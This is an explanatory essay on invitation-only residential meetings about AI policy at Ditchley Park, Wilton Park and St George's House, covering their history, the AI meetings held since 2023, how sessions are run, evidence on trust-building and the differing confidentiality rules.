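# Residential Off-the-Record Meetings on AI Policy at Ditchley, Wilton Park and Similar Houses

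## What the conference houses are and why they hold meetings on AI

On 23 February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, officials, company executives, investors and scientists met at Ditchley Park, a country house in Oxfordshire, to discuss how the new AI models would affect society, the economy and government. The Ditchley Foundation hosted the meeting, and its published account, *AI and creative destruction* (2023), lists 41 participants, including the British government's chief scientific adviser, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and the inventor of the World Wide Web. The account presents the arguments at length but does not attribute them to individuals.

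Conference houses are a small class of foundations and public bodies that hold invitation-only policy meetings at their own residential venues. Guests usually stay for one to three days, eat together and talk on the promise that nobody will quote them by name. Ditchley and Wilton Park, a government agency in West Sussex, are the best-known British examples, and they have hosted about a dozen meetings on AI since the start of 2023.

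### A private charity and a government agency

Sir David Wills, a philanthropist, founded the Ditchley Foundation in 1958 as a privately funded charity to support the alliance between the United States and Europe. According to the foundation's *Our Governance*, his motives were the suffering he remembered from the Second World War and his fear of where the Cold War might lead. The conferences dealt mainly with British-American relations, and that focus still shapes how the foundation is organised. An American affiliate, formed in 1964, and a Canadian one, formed in 1981, recruit participants, sponsor their travel and help to shape the programme. A German board was added in 2023. The foundation is a registered charity, and its trustees are also its directors under company law. An advisory Programme Committee meets three times a year to suggest subjects.

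Wilton Park dates its foundation to 12 January 1946, when Heinz Koeppler set up a centre to help educate German prisoners of war and rebuild democratic institutions in Germany. The name comes from an estate in Buckinghamshire that served as a prisoner-of-war camp, according to *Wiston House (Wiston Park)* in the DiCamillo Companion, a guide to country houses. The conferences moved to Wiston House, a sixteenth-century manor in West Sussex, in 1951 and kept the old name. Koeppler believed that people with strong and opposing beliefs could meet discreetly and learn to agree, or at least to disagree well, an idea he called "heretical". In *Networks for a realigning world*, the present chief executive, Tom Cargill (2026), used the word again for the eightieth anniversary.

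Wilton Park is now an executive agency of the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office (FCDO), so it is part of the ministry but has its own chief executive, board and accounts. The FCDO's *Wilton Park Executive Agency framework document 2025* (2025) renewed the terms of their relationship. Wilton Park's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) records 65 policy events in the year to March 2026, with 3,239 participants from 151 countries, or about 50 people per event. Forty-six of the events took place at Wiston House and the rest elsewhere in Britain or abroad. The agency rents Wiston House on a lease that ends in March 2027, and as of mid-2026 its managers had not settled on a future home.

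Wilton Park's managers describe it as operating within government while maintaining its independence, but they also commit to planning the programme in line with the Foreign Secretary's priorities. Ditchley, a private charity, bases its AI conferences on its own idea of what officials and companies ought to discuss, whereas Wilton Park usually holds one because a partner, often a British government department, wants a particular meeting.

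St George's House, in the grounds of Windsor Castle, is a third British house, with a smaller body of work on AI. It belongs to the College of St George, the religious foundation centred on the castle's chapel, and calls its meetings consultations. Its *AI* (2023) is the final report of a consultation on the threats and opportunities of AI, held less than two weeks before the first intergovernmental AI summit. Four working groups discussed misinformation, social disruption, dangerous activities, and lawmaking and regulation; the organisers deliberately left existential risk off the agenda. The house's set of guest profiles, *AI Biographies* (2025), suggests that it held another AI consultation in or around October 2025.

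| House | Run by | Legal status | Usual length | An AI meeting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park | Ditchley Foundation | Registered charity | Two nights, Thursday to Saturday | Effects of large AI models, February 2023 | Ditchley Foundation |
| Wiston House | Wilton Park | Executive agency of the FCDO | Two nights, sometimes one or none | AI as a counter to weapons-related technologies, June 2025 | Wilton Park |
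| St George's House | College of St George | Part of the College, a Church of England foundation | One night | Threats and opportunities of AI, October 2023 | St George's House |

Similar conference houses exist outside Britain. The Rockefeller Foundation, an American philanthropy, runs the Bellagio Center on Lake Como, and Salzburg Global, a nonprofit, holds its programmes at Schloss Leopoldskron in Austria.

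### What makes a meeting residential

In a residential meeting, participants stay at or near the venue, usually for one to three days, and share meals as well as sessions. These arrangements distinguish residential meetings from several other kinds of gathering where people discuss AI policy.

Public conferences are larger and more publicized than meetings at these houses. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials announced more than 1,400 guests, over 140 forums and more than 300 product debuts for the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. A company's speaker at such an event addresses customers, competitors and reporters at once. At an intergovernmental summit, delegates speak for their states and try to agree on a text, whereas nobody at Ditchley speaks for a state. The director closed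 his note on the February 2023 meeting there with the standard disclaimer that no participant was in any way committed to its content.

A conference house has no duty to publish a record of its meetings and chooses what to release. An official advisory committee, by contrast, has members, a remit and usually a written record. For example, the British Ministry of Defence (MOD) has an AI Ethics Advisory Panel, and the minutes of its May 2024 meeting list by name several people who had declined to attend (MOD, 2024). One of the ministry's most senior officials told the panel that routine publication of its minutes would continue.

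Track 2 dialogues are harder to distinguish from residential meetings because the two categories overlap. Track 2 refers to unofficial talks between people from different countries; in track 1.5, serving officials also take part in a personal capacity. These terms describe who is talking rather than the conditions under which they meet, so a track 2 dialogue can also be residential. Wilton Park calls its UK-Korea High Level Forum, which met in Korea in December 2025, a track two dialogue. The International Dialogue on AI Safety, which brought together scientists from China and Western countries at Ditchley Park in October 2023, was both track 2 and residential.

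Ditchley's AI meeting on 14 April 2026 falls just outside the definition because it had no overnight stay. The venue, host and subject all fit, but it was a private day briefing in a country house. Ditchley's Science and Technology Group discussed the trajectory of AI and its effects on economies and nation-states, with a contribution from Reid Hoffman, the AI investor and co-founder of LinkedIn. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley Science and Technology Group Discussion, Spring 2026* carries the label "hybrid", meaning that people could join remotely. That does not exclude the event, because Ditchley's website gives the February 2023 conference the same label, so some of the 41 participants there may have joined remotely.

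We should be strict about this because private day meetings are common and much cheaper. On 12 October 2023 the British Academy (2023), Britain's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, held a private roundtable with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) on AI for the public good. It was one of four official events before the first AI summit, and it required no overnight stay. If a day meeting like this does as much good as three days at Ditchley, the benefit comes from confidentiality and a good guest list, and the house itself adds little.

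### The meetings on AI since 2023

The two houses have hosted at least these meetings:

- 23–24 February 2023: the Ditchley Foundation's *AI and creative destruction*, on the effects of large AI models (the website gives 25 February as the last day).
- 18–20 October 2023: the International Dialogue on AI Safety at Ditchley Park, which appears with its "Ditchley Statement" in the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications.
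- 25–27 January 2024: the Ditchley Foundation's *Transforming democracy*, on how democratic states can best use AI.
- 22–24 February 2024: the Ditchley Foundation's *Impact of AI on work and education*, on jobs, skills and public understanding.
- 2–4 December 2024: Wilton Park's *Successfully Harnessing AI in Africa*, in partnership with the FCDO and Google.
- 27 February–1 March 2025: the Ditchley Foundation's *Artificial intelligence and national security in 2025* (2025), on threats and how allied democracies should respond.
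- June 2025: a Wilton Park conference on how AI could help to counter technologies related to weapons of mass destruction.
- 26–28 February 2026: the Ditchley Foundation's *AI and work*, on how AI is changing work in national security, science and technology.
- 18–21 March 2026: the Ditchley Foundation's *Digital sovereignty for middle powers in an age of AI*, on how such countries can depend on foreign AI without losing control of essential services.
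- 14 April 2026: the one-day discussion with Reid Hoffman at the Ditchley Foundation.
- 20–22 April 2026: Wilton Park's *Childhood in the age of Artificial Intelligence*, in partnership with DSIT and the child-protection charity NSPCC.
- 11–13 May 2026: Wilton Park's *Harnessing and adopting AI* (2026), on AI in the public services of emerging economies, again with Google and the FCDO.
- 4–6 November 2026: the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley-Lumina Summit*, on what AI means for higher education.

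The list is almost certainly incomplete. Wilton Park leaves some closed events out of its published schedule when the participants or theme are sensitive. Its 2025/26 schedule has 59 entries against a stated total of 65, so about six meetings are unlisted, and outsiders cannot tell whether any of them concerned AI. Ditchley mentions "earlier AI and defence meetings" in the outline of its 2025 conference but does not name them.

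Only one of the thirteen has the word "safety" in its title. The February 2023 conference did spend much of its time on loss of control. Some guests thought artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities, might be only zero to three years away, and some argued that a slowdown was the only responsible step. Ditchley's later programme turned to security, jobs and state capacity. Wilton Park has mostly focused on how governments can adopt AI well and whom it might harm.

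### Why the houses took up AI

Ditchley's director gave his reasons in the February 2023 note. He wrote that ChatGPT had started a race between companies in which risks to society could become secondary. According to the note, private firms were doing 99 per cent of the work, while governments were "clearly utterly unprepared" for the speed of change. The people who understood the models and the people who might have to regulate them worked in different institutions, and a host who knew both groups could bring them together. One idea from the discussion was to educate policymakers quickly.

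Wilton Park's case for holding meetings was more about the time it takes to build trust. Before the first AI summit, programme director Rich Roberts wrote that companies and governments broadly agreed on the need to act but were stuck on what to do. In his view, trust between such different parties builds slowly, so the conversations had to be "continuous and serialised". In March 2026, *Technology, faith and the future of global cooperation* (Cargill, 2026) described helping policymakers to shape norms on AI and cyber security as a growing focus for the agency. Two months later, *Trust, Technology and Global Partnerships* (Cargill, 2026) described a significant programme of engagement to ensure that "AI and tech companies are recognised as serving the interests of people and communities". This is an odd way to state the aim, because a company can win such recognition either by changing what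 it does or by changing what people think of it, and the difference matters when Google is a partner in the meetings.

All of this comes from the hosts, who have an interest in concluding that more such meetings are needed. Ditchley's outline for its March 2026 conference, for example, rests on the claim that no effective international forum brings governments, industry and civil society together on digital sovereignty. That may well be true of digital sovereignty, but by then the same claim about AI in general had become much harder to defend.

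### The AI summit series

The houses' work on AI developed alongside a series of intergovernmental AI summits. Britain convened the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The countries present agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). A second summit followed in Seoul in May 2024 and a third in Paris in February 2025, by which time the emphasis had changed. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, complains that Paris "pivoted to boosterism" and abandoned the caution of the earlier summits. India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026, and Switzerland is due to host the next in Geneva in 2027.

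In early 2023, a house that could seat AI executives next to senior officials offered something fairly scarce. Other forums have since begun to bring them together. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies had a working lunch with the leaders, which Tanner and colleagues call an unprecedented move. In July, the United Nations opened its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva to all 193 member states, with companies and researchers also present. A second session is due in New York in May 2027. The heads of the largest companies no longer need Ditchley to meet a government, so if the houses still offer them anything, it must be longer and more candid conversations.

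### The case in five premises

The case for these meetings rests on five claims. The argument that the meetings improve policy needs the first, second, fourth and fifth to all be true. The third answers the objection that the meetings give companies private access to officials.

1. People speak more frankly when nobody can quote them. Wilton Park surveys its guests, and in 2025/26, 89 per cent of those who answered agreed that their event had fostered "intimate, frank and open exchanges". They had no on-the-record version of the same meeting to compare it with.
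2. The right people come. For AI this means those who build the systems, those who may regulate them and, harder to arrange, those who will live with the results and have no office to represent them.
3. The published notes tell the public enough. "Enough" has to mean enough to judge what officials heard and from what sort of person, given that the notes leave the speakers out.
4. The ideas reach those who decide. Sometimes the decider is in the room: Liz Kendall, the secretary of state responsible for AI, helped to lead the first session of Wilton Park's April 2026 meeting on childhood. More often an idea has to travel, and in the same survey only 41 per cent agreed that their event had helped to inform a change in policy or programmes.
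5. The decisions are better for it. This is the hardest to show, since it takes a view of what the government would have done without the meeting, and a further view that what it did instead was an improvement.

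## How a residential meeting is run, from the first briefing to the last dinner

Ditchley's conference on AI and national security began with lunch on Thursday 27 February 2025 and ended with breakfast on Saturday 1 March. The Ditchley Foundation published the whole programme, including coach times. The programme follows a standard format, and the foundation had used nearly the same timetable for its conference on AI and democracy in January 2024.

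### Two days at Ditchley

The first session, at two o'clock on Thursday, was a briefing on what AI could already do and what was coming next. According to the 2024 programme, such a briefing should establish "a shared level of technical understanding" for the later discussions. Without it, guests who know AI only from the news would spend the first debate catching up with guests who build it. The briefing gives its speakers considerable influence because everyone else reasons from their account for the rest of the conference. If the speakers expect very fast progress, the working groups will probably plan for it.

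Two plenaries, or sessions for all the guests, took up the rest of the afternoon. The first dealt with threats and opportunities for national security and the second with building resilient AI capabilities. In each, the director introduced the speakers, who made opening remarks, and guests then raised their nameplates to ask to speak. This system lets a junior researcher join the queue on the same terms as a senior official and lets the chair decide who goes next. It also slows the discussion, because a guest who wants to answer a point may have to wait while several others talk about something else.

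With 41 participants, as in February 2023, a ninety-minute plenary also leaves each person just over two minutes to speak, even if the opening speakers take no more than their share. That is enough time to state a position but hardly enough to defend it.

On Friday morning the guests split into three working groups so that they could go into more detail. A conference of 41 would put about fourteen people in each group, and two and a half hours of discussion would give each of them nearly eleven minutes. The Ditchley Foundation had set their questions in the terms of reference, the paper that states a meeting's subject and framing:

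- Group A discussed AI capabilities and infrastructure, including where to build data centres and whether the pursuit of artificial general intelligence should become a nationally or internationally governed project.
- Group B discussed defence, deterrence, arms control and ethics. One question was whether AI could weaken deterrence by finding submerged submarines.
- Group C discussed the resilience and cohesion of society, including what governments could tell citizens about the threats without causing panic.

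The groups met twice, with coffee and time for a walk in the grounds between the two sittings. The break was almost as long as the second sitting.

After lunch, each group had about half an hour to report back. Its chair and its rapporteur, the person who summarises the discussion, gave the main points as they saw them, and the other members could then add to the account. Reporting back lets the other guests learn what they missed and the group's own members object to a bad summary.

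A separate conference rapporteur then spoke about the meeting as a whole. The rapporteur's task, according to the programme, was to identify unresolved questions and disagreements as well as any conclusions or recommendations. This was sensible, because a rapporteur who looks only for consensus will tend to find it. But the rapporteur had little time to prepare, since the last group finished at 3.45 and the presentation began at 4.20. The presentation and the guests' replies had 35 minutes in total.

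At 5.30 some of the guests spent an hour on Zoom presenting the findings and taking questions from an audience invited by the foundation from what Ditchley calls its wider community. The session was optional for the guests. Anyone staying at the nearby Bell hotel who took the five o'clock coach to change for dinner missed it, because the coach back left at seven.

Both evenings ended with drinks and dinner, and the second dinner was black tie. The foundation drew up a seating plan for each dinner. Its confidentiality rule covers conversations at the table and in the grounds as well as those in the library.

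| Part of the programme | When | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Technical briefing | Thursday, 2 pm | 1 h 30 min |
| First plenary | Thursday, 4 pm | 1 h 30 min |
| Second plenary | Thursday, 6 pm | 1 h 30 min |
| Working groups | Friday, 9 am and 11.30 am | 2 h 30 min |
| Reports from the groups | Friday, 2 pm | 1 h 45 min |
| Conference rapporteur and close | Friday, 4.20 pm | 40 min |
| All formal sessions | | 9 h 25 min |
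| Zoom briefing | Friday, 5.30 pm | 1 h |
| Meals, breaks and walks | Both days | 13 h 35 min |

The last figure covers the time from lunch to the first coach on Thursday and from breakfast to the first coach on Friday, so it leaves out Saturday's breakfast and any late conversation. Even so, guests had more time outside the sessions than in them. They could use it to question a speaker privately, admit to not understanding something, or make up after a sharp exchange, none of which is easy in front of forty people.

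Some guests slept at the hotel, so "under one roof" is only loosely accurate. Ditchley has changed how much of a conference guests can join remotely. In 2024 speakers in the Americas took part in the briefing and the plenaries by video, whereas in 2025 the foundation reserved Zoom for the final briefing.

### Two other designs

The one-night consultation at St George's House in October 2023 also relied on working groups. St George's House lists 34 people, including a rapporteur. The groups had to produce something different from those at Ditchley, and most of their reports set out what members asked of others and what they offered to do themselves.

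The group on lawmaking, for example, asked for a public website on AI regulation around the world and offered to help create it. The group on misinformation offered an election-security product from Microsoft, whose national technology officer was among the participants. An offer is harder to make than a recommendation, because somebody in the room has to carry it out. Some offers were thin. The misinformation group also put forward "networking" and the "outputs of this consultation". The group on social disruption made requests but listed no offers.

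A scenario workshop starts from imagined futures. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, the department that serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day, non-residential workshop of this kind in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. The organisers sent them a background paper beforehand. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026) is the organisers' own report of the workshop.

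The organisers built their scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the front. They arrived at five pictures of the world in 2030:

1. AI stops improving, but its use keeps spreading.
2. AI comes close to human ability and society depends on it to a dangerous degree.
3. Two or more rivals each control a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability.
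4. One company or government controls the only superintelligence.
5. Nobody can control the superintelligence that someone has built.

Participants discussed the scenarios in breakout groups, with facilitators from the government's foresight unit leading two of them. For each future they worked out the risks and what governments should do. They only had to ask of the scenarios, "What if they occurred?", and did not have to agree on whether any of them was likely. This avoids an argument about how soon artificial general intelligence will arrive, which can easily use up a meeting before the group gets to policy.

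The method also produces fairly specific worries. Participants who discussed a single controlled superintelligence named nuclear conflict as the first risk, because a rival might attack before the gap in power grew too wide. Those who discussed a stall in AI progress thought the spread of existing AI would still transform national security.

The drawback of scenarios is that whoever writes them also shapes the findings. The workshop's overarching finding, according to Cass-Beggs and da Mota, was that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including superintelligence within five years. But the organisers had picked scenarios to bring out neglected risks, and three of the five assumed superintelligence by 2030. People who have spent a day working from that assumption are quite likely to conclude that governments should prepare for superintelligence, so the finding is little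 evidence of how probable they thought it was.

The Ottawa organisers sent participants a draft of the report for comment, so they had a better chance to correct the record than Ditchley's guests had to answer the rapporteur. The Canadian design looks like the better use of a day for a government that already knows which question it wants to work on. Ditchley's looser format makes more sense when the hosts want people to discover which questions matter, or to get to know each other.

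### What organisers advise

In October 2023 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a paper of advice for people planning international meetings on AI safety. The advice is for meetings of mainly technical experts from the United States, China and perhaps other countries, with no official representatives, to discuss catastrophic risks from AI that behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

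Their main advice on atmosphere is to have participants look for the truth together rather than bargain. People working on a shared problem can admit doubt, which is harder for negotiators with a position to protect. Facilitators can encourage this approach by asking open questions, restating a participant's view before replying to it, and finding points of agreement before turning to disputes. They think technical topics help because these more often have a right answer that people can work towards.

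They recommend working groups particularly when the main meeting is stuck. The organisers can hand the question to a few people who have the right expertise or are likely to get on. Their example, from a handbook on track 2 diplomacy, is a group of Indian and Pakistani submariners, whose shared experience might help them past a deadlock between the two delegations. Ditchley instead split everyone into groups at a fixed time, whether or not the plenary had stalled.

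Guest and colleagues do not say how many participants should return for the next meeting. They expect the right balance between new and returning participants to vary from case to case, which is reasonable but gives organisers little help in drawing up a guest list. Newcomers bring new relationships and expertise, while people who meet repeatedly form stronger ties and already know the house rules. Wilton Park's view that trust builds slowly would favour bringing a good number of people back.

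The paper suggests keeping military uses of AI out of the centre of the discussion, because talk of national security encourages people to think about beating rivals rather than about accidents that would hurt everyone. Ditchley's 2025 conference cannot easily follow that advice, because its subject is how allied democracies should defend themselves. It may not need to if the guests are all from friendly countries, but it should expect a more competitive conversation.

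The paper draws on three sources and acknowledges the limits of each. The first is published work on three earlier sets of meetings, found through a non-systematic search: the Pugwash Conferences on nuclear weapons, the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, and a series of workshops on AI ethics that began in 2019. The second is the literature on track 2 diplomacy, mostly two handbooks by experienced practitioners writing about violent conflict. The third is the authors' own reasoning and work on AI governance, though they say they have limited experience of AI safety dialogues. The advice is careful, but it rests on analogy rather than a comparison of meetings run in different ways.

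### Does living under one roof build trust?

Guest and colleagues recommend shared meals and excursions because informal contact seems to have helped at Pugwash and in track 2 talks. Asking participants what they think of each other before and after a meeting is a stronger test of whether such contact helps, but researchers have done this mostly with groups in conflict.

*Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023), a review of the evidence written for the United States Institute of Peace, found that most dialogues seem to have changed their participants for the better. Empathy and trust usually rose in dialogues meant to improve relationships. One study recorded greater trust after a dialogue between Georgians and Abkhaz. But researchers know very little about why this happens, and they disagree about whether it lasts. Some have found that the gains disappear after people go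 home, especially if the conflict continues. Few have run randomised trials, which are the best way to rule out other explanations.

People can also come to trust each other without changing their minds. Fisher and colleagues cite a study of contact between religious groups in conflict that found little effect on prejudice but more generosity and less discrimination. Similarly, an official and an AI executive might leave Ditchley more willing to take each other's calls but with the same views on regulation. Contact can also make attitudes worse, as bad encounters did in research cited by *When the Underdog Apologizes*, an article on apologies between groups in conflict.

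Even a clear rise in trust would not show that the house had caused it. Rouhana (2000), in *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, complained that practitioners treated the problem-solving workshop, a common form of unofficial dialogue, as a package and seldom described what was in it. He wanted them to list the parts, say what change each should produce, and test whether it did. He also warned that people in the field were prone to overestimate their impact. His complaint applies to the conference houses, whose package includes a briefing, a confidentiality rule, two dinners, a country house and a hand-picked guest list, any one of which might explain a rise in trust.

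The most useful study for separating the parts of a residential meeting is *When "Enemies" Become Close* (White, Schroeder and Risen, 2021). It covers seven years of Jewish Israeli and Palestinian campers at Seeds of Peace, a three-week summer camp for teenagers from societies in conflict. The researchers surveyed more than 500 teenagers before and after their stay, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. They also recorded who shared a discussion group, a bunk group or a dining table. The camp assigned these places almost at random, so friends could not simply choose each other.

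Sharing a group made two campers more likely to form a close relationship, and the effect was larger for pairs from opposite sides than for pairs from the same side. In an article for general readers, Schroeder and Risen report that campers who made even one close friend on the other side later had the most positive attitudes towards that side. This second result is weaker evidence of cause, because the camp could assign campers to tables but couldn't decide who became friends.

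This supports the use of seating plans and working groups. It is weaker evidence for having participants stay overnight, because every camper lived at the camp and the researchers had no day camp to compare it with. Spending three weeks at a camp at age fifteen is also very different from attending a two-night meeting in middle age.

Before the American Civil War, many members of Congress lived together in Washington boarding houses, and researchers had long noticed that housemates voted alike. Minozzi and Caldeira (2021), in *Congress and Community*, examined where members of the House of Representatives lived from 1801 to 1861. They found that members tended to choose housemates with similar politics and that housemates who disagreed were more likely to move apart, so some of the apparent influence was selection. Living together did affect votes, but less than scholars had believed, according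 to *Living Together Shaped House Votes*, a summary of the article on a political science data site. At Ditchley the host chooses the guests, which reduces this self-selection, but guests can still decline to come or spend their time with people they already agree with.

None of these studies covers a meeting on AI, and no conference house appears to have published a survey of its guests' attitudes before and after one. Guests at an AI conference also differ from the people studied. Most are professionals from friendly countries, so they may trust each other more easily and have less distrust to lose. The evidence makes it plausible that putting strangers at the same table or in the same small group helps them form relationships. It gives almost no reason to think that staying overnight adds anything, and a well-run day with assigned lunch tables might achieve much of the same effect.

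The houses could test fairly cheaply whether sitting together at dinner affects guests' views, their trust in one another and whom they later contact. Ditchley already assigns seats at two dinners. It could draw some of those seats by lot, ask guests about their views and trust on arrival and departure, and ask six months later whom they had contacted since.

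## The rules on repeating what was said

Ditchley and Wilton Park both ask guests to keep confidences, but each has written its own rule instead of adopting the better-known Chatham House Rule. The three rules differ on whether a guest may quote someone's exact words, say who else attended, or repeat what a neighbour said at dinner.

### What the rules permit

Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs, devised its rule in 1927. Participants are "free to use the information received" but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or of "any other participant". They may therefore repeat an argument but not attribute it to a named official or to somebody at Google. The words "any other participant" also protect people who never spoke. An older version, in guidance from Chatham House (2009), also barred participants from saying they had heard the information at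 an institute meeting. The current rule has no such clause, so participants can say where they heard an idea.

The institute says organisers should not circulate the list of participants beyond the meeting, though they may need to name speakers when they advertise it. It also says nobody should do anything to identify who said what, "either explicitly or implicitly". Both points come from its answers to common questions, which the Ammonia Energy Association's *Chatham House Rule* (2024) reproduces for an industry conference.

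Chatham House's *Code of conduct* allows it to punish a breach at its own events by ending a member's membership immediately or refusing to have a non-member back. Chatham House takes no responsibility for events that others host. Where the host has no sanctions, the rule works only if participants feel morally bound by it, as Chatham House acknowledged in the older guidance.

The Ditchley Rule is stricter about private conversation and looser about attendance. In its programme for the February 2025 conference, the Ditchley Foundation told guests that they could use the substance of the discussion but could not "under any circumstances" tell an outsider who had said what. The same terms applied to exchanges outside the formal sessions and to the audience for the closing Zoom briefing. The foundation also promised not to record the discussions. It describes contributions as made "in strict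 confidence", which is a little misleading, because guests may repeat what was said as long as they don't reveal who said it.

Unlike the Chatham House Rule, Ditchley's rule does not mention affiliation. A guest who told a reporter that "someone from Anthropic" had made a remark would break the Chatham House Rule, but could argue that this did not break Ditchley's rule because naming the company does not disclose who spoke. The argument is weak, because Ditchley also calls all contributions "unattributable".

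Wilton Park calls its sessions "off the record". Its *Event format* states that nobody should quote or identify participants, or reveal where they work, without their express permission. If a speaker chooses to go on the record, the chair announces it at the start. Wilton Park shares participant lists only with those who attend, and the protocol also applies to social media. Journalists may ask other guests for on-the-record interviews, and Wilton Park will find them a room. The protocol refers to "sessions" and "collective discussion", so it is unclear whether it also covers a private conversation at dinner.

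Government lawyers could give the protocol more legal force than its wording suggests. In January 2014 somebody asked the Foreign Office who had been invited to, and who had attended, a Wilton Park conference on the future of Europe. The reply, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 Request Ref* (2014), cites the protocol. Officials withheld the list of attendees because they said releasing it would be an unlawful breach of confidence. They treated this exemption as absolute, so they did not weigh the public interest in disclosure. They also relied on data protection law. This was the ministry's own reading rather than a court's, but it has the odd result that a citizen who asks for the guest list may get a legal refusal even though a guest who repeats what was said faces no stated penalty.

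For journalists, "off the record" has a narrower meaning. The Associated Press defines it as information that a reporter cannot use for publication, and warns that not everyone understands the term in the same way. Wilton Park clearly uses it differently, since it publishes summaries of its own off-the-record meetings. "Not for attribution" is a looser condition. According to Time, a reporter may quote the source and describe them as, for example, "a top White House aide", but may not name them. Oxford University Press' *Levels of attribution*, from a journalism textbook, treats "not for attribution" as another name for "on background". The State Department lets officials speaking on background choose a label such as "Administration official". The Chatham House Rule is stricter than "not for attribution" about describing speakers, since it would forbid a label that revealed their employer,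 but it is much looser than "off the record" about publishing what they said.

| Rule or term | May people use the substance? | May they name the speaker? | May they disclose attendance? | Does it cover dinner? | Stated sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatham House Rule | Yes | No | No, apart from advertised speakers | If the organiser includes dinner in the meeting | Exclusion, but only at Chatham House's own events |
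| Ditchley Rule | Yes | No | No ban stated; Ditchley published its February 2023 list | Yes | None |
| Wilton Park protocol | No ban stated; the host publishes summaries | Only with the speaker's permission | Only with the person's permission | Unclear | None |
| "Off the record" (journalism) | Not in print or broadcast | No | Depends on what reporter and source agree | Depends on what they agree | None |
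| "Not for attribution" (journalism) | Yes, including direct quotation | No, but a job description is allowed | Depends on what reporter and source agree | Depends on what they agree | None |

### Advice, guest lists and reporters

Participants at Wilton Park's April 2026 meeting on childhood and AI suggested that Britain create a youth AI safety institute. *Next Steps* (Dunn, 2026) credits the idea only to "participants". The Chatham House and Ditchley rules would expressly allow an official who was at the meeting to include the idea in advice to a minister who was not. Wilton Park's protocol does not mention the use of ideas, but the agency runs meetings to improve policy and could hardly object.

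The official could not tell the minister whose idea it was, though, because the minister also counts as an outsider. The minister might reasonably treat a proposal from a children's charity differently from the same proposal from a company that sells chatbots to schools. The technology lawyer Kendra Albert objects to summaries written under the Chatham House Rule for this reason, arguing that readers should weigh a corporate lobbyist's claim that the public is too distrustful of companies differently from the same claim by a consumer group. The official knows the source and can discount for it, so the minister has to trust the official's judgement. At Wilton Park the official could also ask the speaker for permission to give a name, but Ditchley's rule makes no provision for that.

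Published guest lists create another difficulty. Ditchley's list for February 2023 includes the inventor of the World Wide Web. If a guest had later written that "one participant drew on the experience of inventing the web", the sentence would have contained no name and identified the speaker completely. Chatham House's guidance on implicit identification rules it out, and Ditchley's ban on disclosing the speaker should be read the same way. (The example is invented.)

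How well a description hides a speaker depends on how many people on the guest list fit it. "A technologist" might fit a dozen guests, but "a founder of an AI company" might fit two, and a reader who knows both can often guess which one spoke. Albert sees the same problem with giving a speaker's background instead of a name, which is safe only if enough people in the room share that background. A careful guest therefore has to make the remark vaguer or leave it out. This most affects remarks by people with unusual experience, who are often the ones worth hearing.

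A host can avoid some of this by keeping the list private, as Wilton Park does, but St George's House published the names, job titles and employers of its guests in October 2023. Guest and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that organisers name only the participants who benefit from publicity and state that the list is partial. Secrecy can attract people who would face political trouble for attending, but attending publicly can give participants credibility.

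Guests also find it hard to keep attendance secret. In *On the Chatham House Rule*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Scott Garrabrant describes forwarding his wife a logistics email, which showed every participant's address, so that she would know what to pack for him. Many people he asked at such events did not know that the rule covered attendance. He would have guests keep attendance secret only for those who ask. Some commenters thought he was reading the rule too literally. Their disagreement somewhat supports his point, because people cannot all rely on a rule they understand differently.

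When reporters attend, the question arises whether they may quote speakers directly. In June 2026 a reporter from BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, attended a discussion at the British High Commission in Ottawa under the Chatham House Rule. The meeting was not residential, but the rule works the same way at residential meetings. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* names the venue and quotes an unnamed "AI policy advisor" at length. The adviser said "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, because Canada lacked the chips to give the demand any force. The adviser wanted a coalition of middle powers, countries with some influence but less than the United States or China.

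The article appears to comply with the Chatham House Rule, which permits use of the information and does not forbid exact quotation. At Wilton Park the same quotation would have needed the adviser's permission. At Ditchley it would be borderline, because guests may use the "substance" of a remark and it is doubtful that this includes the exact words. A distinctive turn of phrase can identify a speaker to anyone who knows them. An outlet with stricter standards might have left the quotation out even if the host allowed it. The Associated Press, for example, generally bars anonymous opinions.

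BetaKit also quotes an unnamed advocate, recently in California, who said that people working on frontier AI at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were "very concerned" about the speed of development, doubted that the American government was a "reliable, good-faith actor", and wanted middle powers to step in. The claim is serious, but it reached readers third-hand. They cannot tell how many employees said it, how senior they were, or whether the advocate sought out people who already agreed. The Chatham House Rule protected the advocate but not the employees, who were not participants, so their anonymity depended on the advocate's discretion.

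### An unreleased capability

Suppose that over dinner at Ditchley, an employee of an AI company tells a group that includes an official, an investor and a researcher from a rival company that her company's next, unreleased model can do something no public model can. Such a mix of guests is plausible. In November 2024 the Ditchley Foundation held a separate meeting to bring officials together with venture capital and private equity investors.

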